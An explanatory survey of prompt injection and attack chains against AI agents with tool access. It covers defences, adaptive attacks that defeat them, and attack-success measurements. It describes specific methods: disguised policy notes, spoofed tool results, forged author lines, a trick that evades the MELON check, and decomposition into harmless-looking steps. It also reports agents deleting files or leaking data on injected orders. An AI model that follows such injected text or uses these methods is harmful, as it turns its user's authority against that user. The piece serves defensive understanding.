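# Prompt Injection and Attack Chains in AI Agents with Tool Access

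## Agents, instructions and authority

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a file, reads the result, and chooses again until it finishes the task. To be useful, an agent needs access to its user's files, accounts and networks. It also has to read text from outside, much of it written by people its user has never met. Prompt injection exploits this combination. An attacker places instructions in text that the model reads, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or of the company that operates it. The attack got its name in 2022, and in October 2025 OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, still called it "a frontier, unsolved security problem". *Prompt injection* (2025), the developer Simon Willison's collected posts on the subject, reprints Stuckey's statement with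 comments.

### The agent loop

When a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug that someone reported in her project's public issue tracker, the software around the model, called the harness, first assembles the context, which is everything the model will read. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) lists what goes into the context for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: a system message with general rules such as coding standards, a list of available tools, files of standing instructions for the project, facts about the local machine, and the developer's request.

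The model reads all this and produces either a reply to the developer or a tool call, a structured request such as "fetch this bug report". The model cannot fetch anything itself. The harness checks the request against its permissions, carries it out and adds the result to the context as text. The model then reads the context again, including the bug report, and produces the next call, such as a request to open the source file that the report mentions, run the tests or edit a line. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes the same division of labour, in which the model reasons and the harness runs the commands, collects the output, manages permissions and ends the loop. When the developer sends a follow-up message, the harness puts the whole history into the next prompt, including old tool outputs.

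A single turn may involve hundreds of tool calls, according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, and the prompt may grow enough to fill the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once. Late in a long task, the developer's one-sentence request sits among pages of material that she did not write and probably has not read.

Anyone can file a bug report on a public project. Willison gives the example of a report, passed to Codex, with instructions to run a short script and post the output. Such requests are common in honest bug reports, but this script would send the project's latest changes to an outside server. When he wrote, Codex had internet access off by default, so the script couldn't have sent anything unless the developer had turned it on. That protection works whether or not the model notices anything odd about the report.

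### One stream of text

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. The system message, the developer's request and the stranger's bug report all reach it in that one sequence. The harness wraps each part in role tags that mark it as system text, user text, tool output or the model's own reasoning. AI companies train their models to give system text priority over user text and to treat tool output as information, never as instructions.

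A role tag is weaker than it looks because it is just more input to the model, and its effect depends on what the model has learned to do with it. File permissions, by contrast, are enforced by the operating system, which checks them whenever a program tries to open a file, whatever the program does. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured what models have learned to do with role tags. The study wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a "role probe", to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same under every tag, the probe could learn only from the tag's own effect on the activations.

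They then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. With the correct tags, the probe gave the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning, compared with 3% for the user's text. The average for the model's reasoning was 83% with all tags removed and 85% with the entire conversation wrapped in user tags. In the latter case, the probe gave that reasoning a 2% probability of being user text. When the researchers tagged text in the style of a user's request as tool output, the probes in three of the models tested still gave it a 79% to 88% probability of being user text.

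So models do tell roles apart, quite sharply in a normal conversation, but they go by how the text sounds, which an attacker controls. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probe found the least role confusion and 70% where it found the most. Probes need a model's internal states, which outsiders cannot read in closed commercial models, so this is direct evidence only about models with open weights.

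### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted an experiment with GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model. He asked it to translate a text into French, but the text was an instruction to ignore the translation and print a boast instead. GPT-3 printed the boast, and did so again after he added a warning that the text might contain such tricks. The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. A Twitter user had used the phrase that May, but Willison's post popularized it. Later that week, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any mention of remote work, and users soon got it to make threats and reveal its instructions.

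These are cases of direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types into an application and overrides its developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions arrive in content that the agent reads while working for someone else, as in the bug report. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its makers trained it to refuse or its operator told it to refuse.

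A jailbreak and a prompt injection can each happen without the other, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Suppose a person alone with a chatbot asks for a napalm recipe in the form of a bedtime story that a grandmother used to tell. If the model complies, that is a jailbreak but not an injection, because the user's words override no developer's instructions and no third party's text is involved. Now suppose a stranger emails someone whose AI assistant handles her mail, and the email asks for the latest sales figures to be sent to an outside address. If the assistant forwards them, that is an injection without a jailbreak, because forwarding mail is the assistant's job and the same request from its owner would be proper. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that an injection alone may be enough when it asks for something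 the model would do under benign conditions.

An injection can happen without an attacker. In June 2024 Willison described a chatbot that someone had built on the documentation of one of his software projects. When a user asked it for the meaning of life, it answered as a witty gerbil. The search step had retrieved release notes containing a sample prompt about a gerbil, and the model followed the sample as an instruction.

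The distinction is useful in practice because a filter trained on known jailbreaks may well catch the napalm story, but the sales email contains nothing harmful for it to recognise. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology nonetheless filed jailbreaking under direct prompt injection in a 2024 taxonomy, which Willison called a misclassification. Two widely used catalogues of threats, OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE ATLAS, also treat jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, according to *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, a blog post by the vendor Pillar Security. The broad usage has some merit because the two overlap. Many chat products put some of their safety rules in the system message, so an injection that overrides the message is also a jailbreak. For agents, though, the broad usage obscures the most important case, in which the model does something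 normal for the wrong person.

### Who the attacker is

A threat model is a statement of who attacks, what they can reach and what they want. Two threat models recur in research on agents, and they call for different defences.

The attacker may be the user, who wants the model to help with something it would otherwise refuse, or wants something she can't normally access, such as the application's hidden instructions. She can see the replies, rephrase and try again. These attacks can harm the operator and anyone against whom the model's help is used.

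The attacker may instead be in the environment, in which case the user is the victim. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced this threat model in February 2023, in *Not what you've signed up for*, with the question "what if it is not the user prompting?" They argued that when an application feeds retrieved text to a language model, processing that text is comparable to executing arbitrary code, and they demonstrated attacks on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. An attacker can leave instructions on a web page or in a code repository, or email them to an assistant that reads the inbox. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and instructions on that page affected the model even when the user couldn't see them.

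The environment attacker usually cannot see the conversation or try again within it, but Brodt and colleagues point out that one poisoned page can compromise every user whose application retrieves it. This attacker also gains more, because a user who injects instructions into her own coding agent mostly gets access she already had, while a stranger who injects them through a bug report gets that user's access.

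An attacker's instructions can also arrive as user input. Greshake and colleagues mention a trick in which a website secretly adds instructions to text that visitors copy. When a visitor pastes the text into a chatbot, the instructions are tagged as the user's, even though the user is the victim.

### What the attacker is after

A hijacked agent carries out an attacker's instructions with its user's authority. Some older concepts from computer security help explain how much damage it can do.

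A credential is a secret, such as a password, key or access token, that a system accepts as proof of identity. The system generally cannot verify who is using the secret, so someone who copies the developer's token can often act as her from another machine until the token expires or she revokes it. Exfiltration means moving a secret, or any other data, to a place where the attacker can read it.

A privilege is a permission that a system grants to an identity, such as permission to read a repository or delete a database. An agent that runs under the developer's account has all her privileges by default, including those that the bug fix does not need. The principle of least privilege is to grant only the permissions that the current task requires. Brodt and colleagues also apply the word to models, where "privilege" means a model's willingness to use abilities that it was trained or instructed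 in the system message to withhold. This sense is much looser, because a refusal depends only on the model's own behaviour, whereas an operating system enforces a file permission.

Persistence is attacker influence that outlasts the session in which it began. On an ordinary computer, it might be a hidden program that starts with the machine. Many agents also keep notes or standing instructions that the harness loads into every new session, and an injection copied into these can persist. Greshake and colleagues listed this threat in 2023.

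A sandbox limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. The limit comes from outside the model, usually from the operating system or a virtual machine, so tricking the model does not weaken it. But the sandbox can have gaps, and a hijacked agent can still use whatever the sandbox's owner allows.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers encountered the underlying problem decades before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user learned the billing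 file's name and gave it as the destination for his debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing records were lost.

The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and he got the compiler to write to it for him without any component malfunctioning. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, with no way to specify which to use for a given file. He finds the obvious fixes inadequate. Checking for the billing file's name would not protect the directory's other sensitive files or those added later. Refusing all writes to the directory would block some users with legitimate reasons to write there. Tymshare added a way for the program to switch between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications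 needed more than two.

His solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, the system gives it another for the statistics file, and the compiler uses each for its intended purpose. A user who has no capability for the billing file can't give one to the compiler, and so can't direct it to write there.

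The coding agent is a deputy in the same position. It holds the developer's authority but takes suggestions from a bug report whose author has none. Hardy's remedy relies on the deputy using the right authority for each request. A compiler does that reliably once a programmer has written the code, but a model that can mistake a stranger's sentence for its user's may use the user's capability for the stranger.

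### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, a flaw that has affected websites for almost thirty years. Programs use SQL to query databases. A carelessly written program builds a query by inserting a visitor's input, such as a username, directly into a command, so a visitor who enters a fragment of SQL instead of a name can make the database run it. The standard fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the username separately. The database then treats the username as a value, even if it looks like a command.

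In 2022 Willison hoped for a model with one input for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already had a model with separate inputs, and that it still followed instructions placed in the data input. By April 2023 he had concluded that parameterised prompts, which keep the two separate, were "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to build on the existing architecture.

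Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) came to a similar view. It had once suggested that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In December 2025 the centre's technical director for platforms research, David C, called the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, because it leads engineers to expect the same kind of fix. A database handles commands and values by different mechanisms, and parameterised queries rely on that difference. Inside a language model, he writes, there is "only ever 'next token'". Detecting suspicious text, marking data as data and training models to prefer real instructions can all make attacks harder, but they add a distinction that is not built into the technology.

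"Does not have one" is slightly too strong, because the role probes showed that models do form a notion of who is speaking. His conclusion still holds, because a notion that an attacker can trigger by imitation is not a security boundary. He thinks there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

Brodt and colleagues reject the analogy because it also understates the damage. SQL injection mostly stays within the database, while an injected prompt can reach whatever the application can. Prompt injection is also less predictable. The same SQL attack on the same flaw gives the same result every time, but an injected prompt may take over a model on one run and fail on the next, so researchers report success rates instead of a yes or no.

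David C proposes thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and limit its consequences. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. For an agent with tools, he describes the worst case as equivalent to giving the attacker direct access to those tools.

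## How injected text takes over an agent, and how often models resist

Suppose a user asks her assistant to move a meeting. The agent calls its calendar tool, and the harness adds the calendar entry to the context. Someone else has left a note in the entry. According to the note, a new company policy requires anyone who reschedules a meeting to log the change by deleting a temporary file from the shared drive. The context now holds a request from the user and what looks like a rule about how to carry it out. If the model treats the note as part of the job, its next output is a call to delete the file. The harness checks the call against the agent's permissions and runs it, because the user is allowed to delete files there. The agent then moves the meeting and tells her that it has been moved.

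In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested a note much like this one, which was written by an automated search and got past Protect AI's injection detector. Like the emailed request for sales figures, the note needs no jailbreak. The attacker only has to make the deletion look like a step in the user's task. Another successful injection in the study presented the attacker's actions as a credential check required before the user's request. Many of the successful injections did not openly try to override the user.

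### Where the text comes from

*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarises how several AI companies' documents rank the text an agent receives by authority. The model maker's hard rules come first, followed by the platform's system message, the developer's instructions and the user's message. Tool outputs, web pages, retrieved documents, uploaded files and messages from other agents have no authority.

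A web page often has several authors, as when a shop controls its product page but any customer can add a review. Attackers can also hide text from human readers while leaving it visible to a model by shrinking it to a single pixel, making it almost transparent, or putting it in the page's HTML comments or metadata (Help Net Security, *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, 2026).

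Email is more direct, because anyone who knows an address can write to it, and an assistant that summarises the inbox will read the message even if its owner never opens it. EchoLeak, an attack that Microsoft confirmed, took data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without a click from the victim. The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient instead of the assistant and phrased them as routine steps, which Damianakis and Psounis interpret as a way to evade a classifier. According to a 2026 report from the security company Menlo, cited in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, 36% of consumers have given agents access to their email and 20% to their financial accounts.

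Besides issues such as the bug report, coding agents read strangers' comments and proposed changes (pull requests). They also read the repository itself, including documentation, code comments and, in some cases, planted instruction files that change the agent's settings. Error reports are easier to overlook. An error message often repeats the input that caused the failure, which a stranger may have typed into a web form. Genuine error messages also tend to suggest a fix, so an instruction in one does not look out of place.

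An agent learns what a tool does from a short description written by the tool's supplier. The description is in the model's context before it starts work, whether or not the agent uses the tool. Many tools now connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside services. Companies generally give tool definitions the same priority as the developer's instructions, but Damianakis and Psounis note that MCP treats descriptions as untrusted by default.

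A malicious tool can cause harm without injection. The supplier of an MCP package called postmark-mcp published fifteen clean versions, then added one line of code that sent data out, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). Even perfect resistance to injection would not have helped, because the harm was in the program, not in text the model read. The attack exploited users' trust in an update, and the fix is to review and pin software versions.

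### False facts instead of orders

An attacker can also change the facts an agent works from without changing its instructions. Researchers from Seoul National University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the company Largosoft called this "agent data injection" in July 2026. The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) describes three demonstrations on products in use.

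The first targets browser agents, including Claude in Chrome and Google's Antigravity. These tools number the buttons and links on a page, and the model picks one by its number. A product review reused the number of a real button, so an agent trying to open the full review clicked "Buy Now". In another demonstration, a comment on GitHub, the code-hosting site, carried a forged author line that made it seem to come from a project maintainer. A developer who had told Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI to apply the maintainer's fix got the attacker's command instead. The researchers also wrote a pull request that contained a fake record of a safety check. The agent assumed the check had been done, judged the code safe and moved to merge it.

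All three rely on the way harnesses package data. Quotation marks, brackets and line breaks mark where a sender's name ends and the message body begins. An ordinary program parses this punctuation by strict rules, but a language model infers the structure from how the text looks. Similar-looking punctuation inside a comment can therefore cause the model to process part of the comment as a separate field or tool result, even when a strict parser would treat it as ordinary text.

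This is a borderline case of prompt injection because the attacker gives no instructions. The agent keeps doing the user's task but relies on false information, so a defence that looks for injected instructions has little to detect. Human approval did not help much. Claude in Chrome asks for approval before it clicks, but it did not say which element it was about to click. The coding agents showed their reasoning along with the command, but that reasoning relied on the same false information, so a developer who approves on that basis has checked only that the reasoning is consistent. It would be better for the harness to get facts such as the author's identity directly from GitHub and show them separately from the comment.

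### How attackers build an injection

An attacker limited to 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can write 100,000^50 = 10^250 different texts, which is too many to test. In PIAtlas, a taxonomy published in October 2026, Damianakis and Psounis try to divide this space into a small number of methods. They set aside the channel and the attacker's goal, and identify six things an attacker can change about a text while keeping its request the same. Each relates to a decision the model makes before it acts.

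| Class | What the attacker changes | General form | Defence aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | A plain command, or an extra step in the user's task | Training models to rank instructions; detecting drift from the task |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Text laid out like a system message, an earlier turn or a tool result | Marking and separating untrusted text |
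| Obfuscation | How easily a check can read it | Encoded, translated, split or reworded text | Decoding text before checking it |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | A claim of authority, consent or urgency | Verifying authority outside the prompt |
| Scenario framing | The situation | A role, a game, a fiction or a supposed special mode | Training models to behave the same in any frame |
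| Output coercion | The form of the reply | A fixed opening or format, or a ban on refusing | Checking outputs against a required format |

The calendar note is mostly social engineering, since it cites a policy as a reason. The forged tool result in the pull request is structural spoofing.

Damianakis and Psounis collected 444,498 distinct attack instructions from 20 public datasets and had a language model label 8,663 of them using six classes. On a sample of 300, the model's labels agreed closely with those the first author assigned without seeing them. The typical benchmark attack combined two classes, and 77% used only one or two. Obfuscation almost never appeared alone. The rest of the labelled attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked an email assistant with working defences. The competitors preferred methods that are rare in the benchmarks, so a good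 benchmark score may be a poor guide to how well an agent resists the attacks people choose when they face defences.

The taxonomy is a limited guide to real attacks because it draws on public collections that lean towards English and towards email assistants. The paper also describes its count of six as a heuristic. It found that only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and another competition reached their goal.

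### What people have planted, and what it has done

Injections now appear on the open web, but they are rare. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. Google searched an archive of 2 to 3 billion pages a month, covering blogs, forums and comment sections but not social media. It found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security. Many of the other injections were harmless, such as jokes telling an AI to change its tone or requests that it remind readers to check facts.

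In April 2026 the security company Forcepoint published ten injections found on public web pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes several. One falsely claimed that the copyright owner had forbidden AI systems to answer questions about the page. Another instructed the model to credit a named consultant and recommend him to the user. A third was meant to make coding agents delete files, a fourth requested a secret key, and a fifth gave full instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment. Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani took the exact amount and steps as a sign that the payment injection was ready for use and not just a probe.

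That is evidence of intent, but the accounts of both surveys name no agent that obeyed and no person who lost money or data. Neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and suspected organised tooling. Both surveys probably caught the cruder attempts. Forcepoint searched for stock phrases, such as a demand to disregard earlier instructions, and a text like the calendar note contains none. By August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks on agents.

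Demonstrations by researchers are stronger evidence that real products can fail, but they don't show that anyone was harmed either. EchoLeak is one example. Damianakis and Psounis also list a confirmed flaw in GitHub Copilot that let an injection run code on the user's machine.

Attacks on AI software have done confirmed harm to users, but not always through prompt injection. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, filled the 2025 edition of its agent security review with plausible threats and the 2026 edition with recorded vulnerabilities, vendors' advisories and breach reports. OWASP links injection to six of its ten risk categories. That is a judgement about how attacks work, not a count of incidents, so it is weak support for the headline of Help Net Security's summary of the new edition, which blames prompt injection for most failures in production. The summary's leading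 case is LiteLLM, a package that connects agent software to models. A compromised version was available for three hours in March 2026 and had nearly 47,000 downloads. The harm reached users through an ordinary software download and didn't depend on a model reading planted text.

### Training, marking and filtering

Developers try to make the model resist injections or to catch them before the model reads them. The main training method teaches an instruction hierarchy, the ranking of sources described above. Developers build examples in which a low-ranked source contradicts a high-ranked one, such as a web page that tells the agent to abandon the user's task, and reward the model for keeping to the task.

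The model still has to recognise where the text came from. Ye and colleagues' role probes showed that models rely heavily on style to do this. Damianakis and Psounis cite an attack in which text inside a tool's output overrode the hierarchy by imitating the chat format's control markers.

Marking changes the prompt instead of the model. Microsoft's version, spotlighting, uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text and tells the model how to treat each. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. Neither would obviously help with the calendar note, because the model in that case is still following the request to move the meeting but is wrong about what the request involves.

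An input classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that reads incoming text and flags likely injections. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists one from Microsoft, Prompt Shields, which the company uses alongside spotlighting. Classifiers are easy to add because the main model doesn't have to change. But a classifier strict enough to stop the calendar note would also stop many real notes about company policy.

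It can also miss text that the main model can decode. Researchers at Salt Labs tested Manus, a general-purpose agent, through its connection to Gmail. Manus recognised their first hidden instruction and warned the user. They then put a harmless test program, written in an obscure form of JavaScript, in an email. Manus ran the program while trying to decode it and warned the user only afterwards, TechRadar reports. Manus's developer has since fixed the flaw.

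Other defences test whether untrusted text can control a model. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret word to repeat, followed by the untrusted text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably taken over the model, so the system rejects the text. MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a plain request to summarise the tool outputs. A tool call that appears in both runs probably came from the untrusted text, because the second run didn't include the user's request. Both methods assume that the attacker doesn't know about the test or can't write text that evades it.

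### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Until recently most researchers tested such defences on fixed lists of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued in October 2025 that this shows very little, because a real attacker changes the attack when it fails. They attacked twelve published defences, ten with prompt injection and two with jailbreaks, using a method they expected to work against each.

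In each method, the attacker proposed some texts, scored how close each came to the goal, and used the best to propose the next batch. One version used a language model to vary the most promising texts. Another trained a language model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its texts scored well. A third used the target model's internal calculations to choose tokens. The researchers also held an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

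Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attacker reaches the goal. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents doing office tasks, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, rose from 2% on the fixed attacks to 96%. Against StruQ, which also relies on training, the attack worked in every case tested, often by imitating a system message. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four classifiers and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard.

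The traps did little better. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without details of how the defence worked, and 95% of the time with them. It found a conditional instruction for any system that was only summarising to ignore the rest of the injected text, so the second run stayed clean and MELON had nothing to compare. On a subset of the tests, human competitors collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

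These rates are for a strong attacker. The researchers did not tightly limit the attacker's computing power, and in the classifier tests the attacker could see the classifier's confidence score after each try. Someone who leaves an injection in a web page comment can't see those scores, but can often buy access to the same product and practise on it. The rates also aren't comparable across defences, because the researchers used different benchmarks for different defences. The results do show that a low success rate for fixed attacks is poor evidence of safety. Nasr and colleagues still recommend classifiers as one layer of defence because they stop unsophisticated attacks, which would include most of those Forcepoint found.

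The study is also relevant to training models. Earlier work on image recognition found that training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection, and that models became more robust only when training kept producing new attacks against the current version. OpenAI now takes a similar approach with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it uses in training. But Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injections left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may contain the same attack many times.

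### What developers report about current models

Developers publish test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes both internal and external results. In OpenAI's own tests with GPT-Red, the model resisted indirect injections 99.79% of the time, averaged over single queries, up from 96.23%. That score may overstate the model's resistance, because GPT-Red also acts as the attacker in training.

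The external test came from Gray Swan, a company that collects attacks on AI systems through competitions. The test used 1,810 attacks on agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. With safeguards on and 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) that the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5 or better on every injection test. It also warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions, at least in some circumstances. In tests of agents without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. Those requests came from the user rather than from injected text, so a model can get better at resisting injection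 while becoming more willing to help a malicious user.

*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Opus 5, released in July, on a Gray Swan benchmark. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15, compared with 16.5% with 15 attempts against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company. Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser-agent scenarios with its safeguards on, which prompted The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

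Zero out of 129 is a good result, but the sample is small. Even if the scenarios were a random selection of what a browser agent meets, the true share of vulnerable ones could be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. Attackers also look for vulnerable scenarios rather than picking at random.

Results for slightly older models show how much the conditions matter. The figures below come from three system cards. VentureBeat published the figures for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 in separate articles.

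| Model and date | Type of agent | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Coding, tool use and computer use | 15 | On | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Browser, with extended reasoning | 1 | Off | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Browser, with extended reasoning | 1 | On | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface, with extended reasoning | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
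| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface, with extended reasoning | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface, with extended reasoning | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | Off | 0% |

Opus 4.6 ranged from completely resistant to usually vulnerable, depending on the task. Safeguards cut the rate of successful attacks on Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 60, but a persistent attacker still succeeded against Opus 4.6 more often than not with safeguards on.

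### One attempt and many

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how often strong attacks succeeded against the late-2025 model on Gray Swan's benchmark. The success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 4.7%, that is 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

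The gap arises because some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. If an attack always worked in 4.7% of scenarios and never in the rest, its success rate would stay at 4.7% however often the attacker tried. If all scenarios were equally vulnerable, the rate would follow the formula. Real results lie in between, so testers have to measure both the one-attempt and many-attempt rates because they can't reliably calculate the second from the first.

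The relevant rate depends on the attacker. The one-attempt rate roughly estimates the risk to a user whose agent happens to open one poisoned page. The many-attempt rate is closer to the risk for a company targeted by a determined attacker, who can send a new email every day. An attacker who doesn't care whom he hits can make many attempts with a single text. If 10,000 agents read it and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying, he can expect to hijack about 20.

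### Why the figures are hard to compare

Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% are hard to compare, even though both come from Gray Swan and both allow 15 attempts. Anthropic's figures give GPT-5.6 Sol a rate of 20.0%, while OpenAI's give it 27.0%. That seven-point difference for one model is larger than the 6.5-point gap between Opus 5 and Astra. The two companies may have used different selections of attacks or different versions or settings of the model.

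The unit of measurement also varies. Anthropic reports browser results per attempt and per scenario. A scenario counts as lost if any attempt succeeds, so the per-scenario figure is at least as high. OpenAI has published the share of attacks that the model resisted, where higher is better. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, it tested only connections to outside services and attacks that it already knew, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI has since retired that test because recent models score too well for the results to distinguish them. Direct and indirect injection also need separate figures. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates when attacks came through the chat and higher ones when they came through tools and outside content.

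An agent's measured resistance can depend as much on the test as on the model. OpenAI also gave its agents a browsing task in an environment where planted messages on a simulated message board urged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the messages in 52% of samples, and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% does not estimate how often Sol would follow such messages in ordinary use. But the rate is far higher than in any of Sol's other injection results, and a buyer who had seen only those would not have expected it.

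Gray Swan's benchmark is the closest to an independent comparison, although the developers published these results themselves. The attacks in OpenAI's version came from competitions held in early 2026, before Astra's release, so the attackers could not adapt them to Astra. By the standard of Nasr and colleagues, this is a test against fixed attacks. An attacker who can practise on the finished model may achieve a success rate above 8.5%.

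## How limited jailbreaks add up to a harmful act

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an attack by someone who has gained access to another person's agent. The attacker asks the agent to compress a patent application into a ZIP archive to save space, then to delete the original, since the archive holds everything. The attacker then says that the disk is filling up and asks the agent to delete all ZIP files, claiming that they are usually just old downloads. The agent complies and destroys the only remaining copy of the application.

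Any of these requests could come from an honest person. The request to delete ZIP files reads the same whether or not one of them holds the last copy of something important. A check limited to that request cannot tell the two cases apart, so it either blocks ordinary tidying or allows the loss. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes the problem formally. An attacker with a harmful goal h sends requests q₁, q₂, …, qₖ that together achieve h, although no single request does, so a filter that looks for h in each request separately will not find it.

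Splitting a harmful goal in this way is called decomposition. Some of the pieces are not quite harmless. For example, the attacker may need the agent to display a password on the screen or accept an unproven claim of ownership. A limited jailbreak is an input that gets the agent to take one such step, which looks minor on its own. An attack can combine limited jailbreaks with requests that the agent would grant to anyone.

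### Four ways to spread out the harm

An attacker can split a harmful task into several requests within one conversation. All the requests are then in the model's context, so the model could in principle recognize their combined purpose. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* attributes the model's failure to do so to safety training that teaches it to detect harm in the latest prompt but not to reason about what a series of prompts is leading to.

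If the attacker opens a new session for each part, the model can't consider the parts together. The parts are still connected through what each session leaves behind, such as a file that one session saves and the next opens without any record of why it exists.

Unlike decomposition, which hides the harm from the model, gradual escalation ends with a request that the model would refuse if it came first. The attacker leads up to it with a series of smaller requests, each slightly bolder than the one before, so that the harmful one looks like a natural next step and the model is less likely to refuse it.

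Tool calls can also combine to cause harm, whatever the user's requests look like. For example, an agent with permission to read a private file and post on a public page can publish the file. Access-control lists usually check one call at a time, as Li and colleagues point out, so they allow both calls. A single user request or text planted by a stranger can trigger such a combination.

Attackers mix these methods. The patent example splits a task within a conversation and composes three permitted tool calls.

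### Chains of harmless tool calls

Li and colleagues generated attacks like the patent example automatically. One language model planned a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the last was harmful. Another ran each call in the test environment and fixed any that failed. A third wrote user messages that would plausibly lead to the early calls. An attacking model then had three turns to get the agent to make the final call, and could adjust its approach after each reply.

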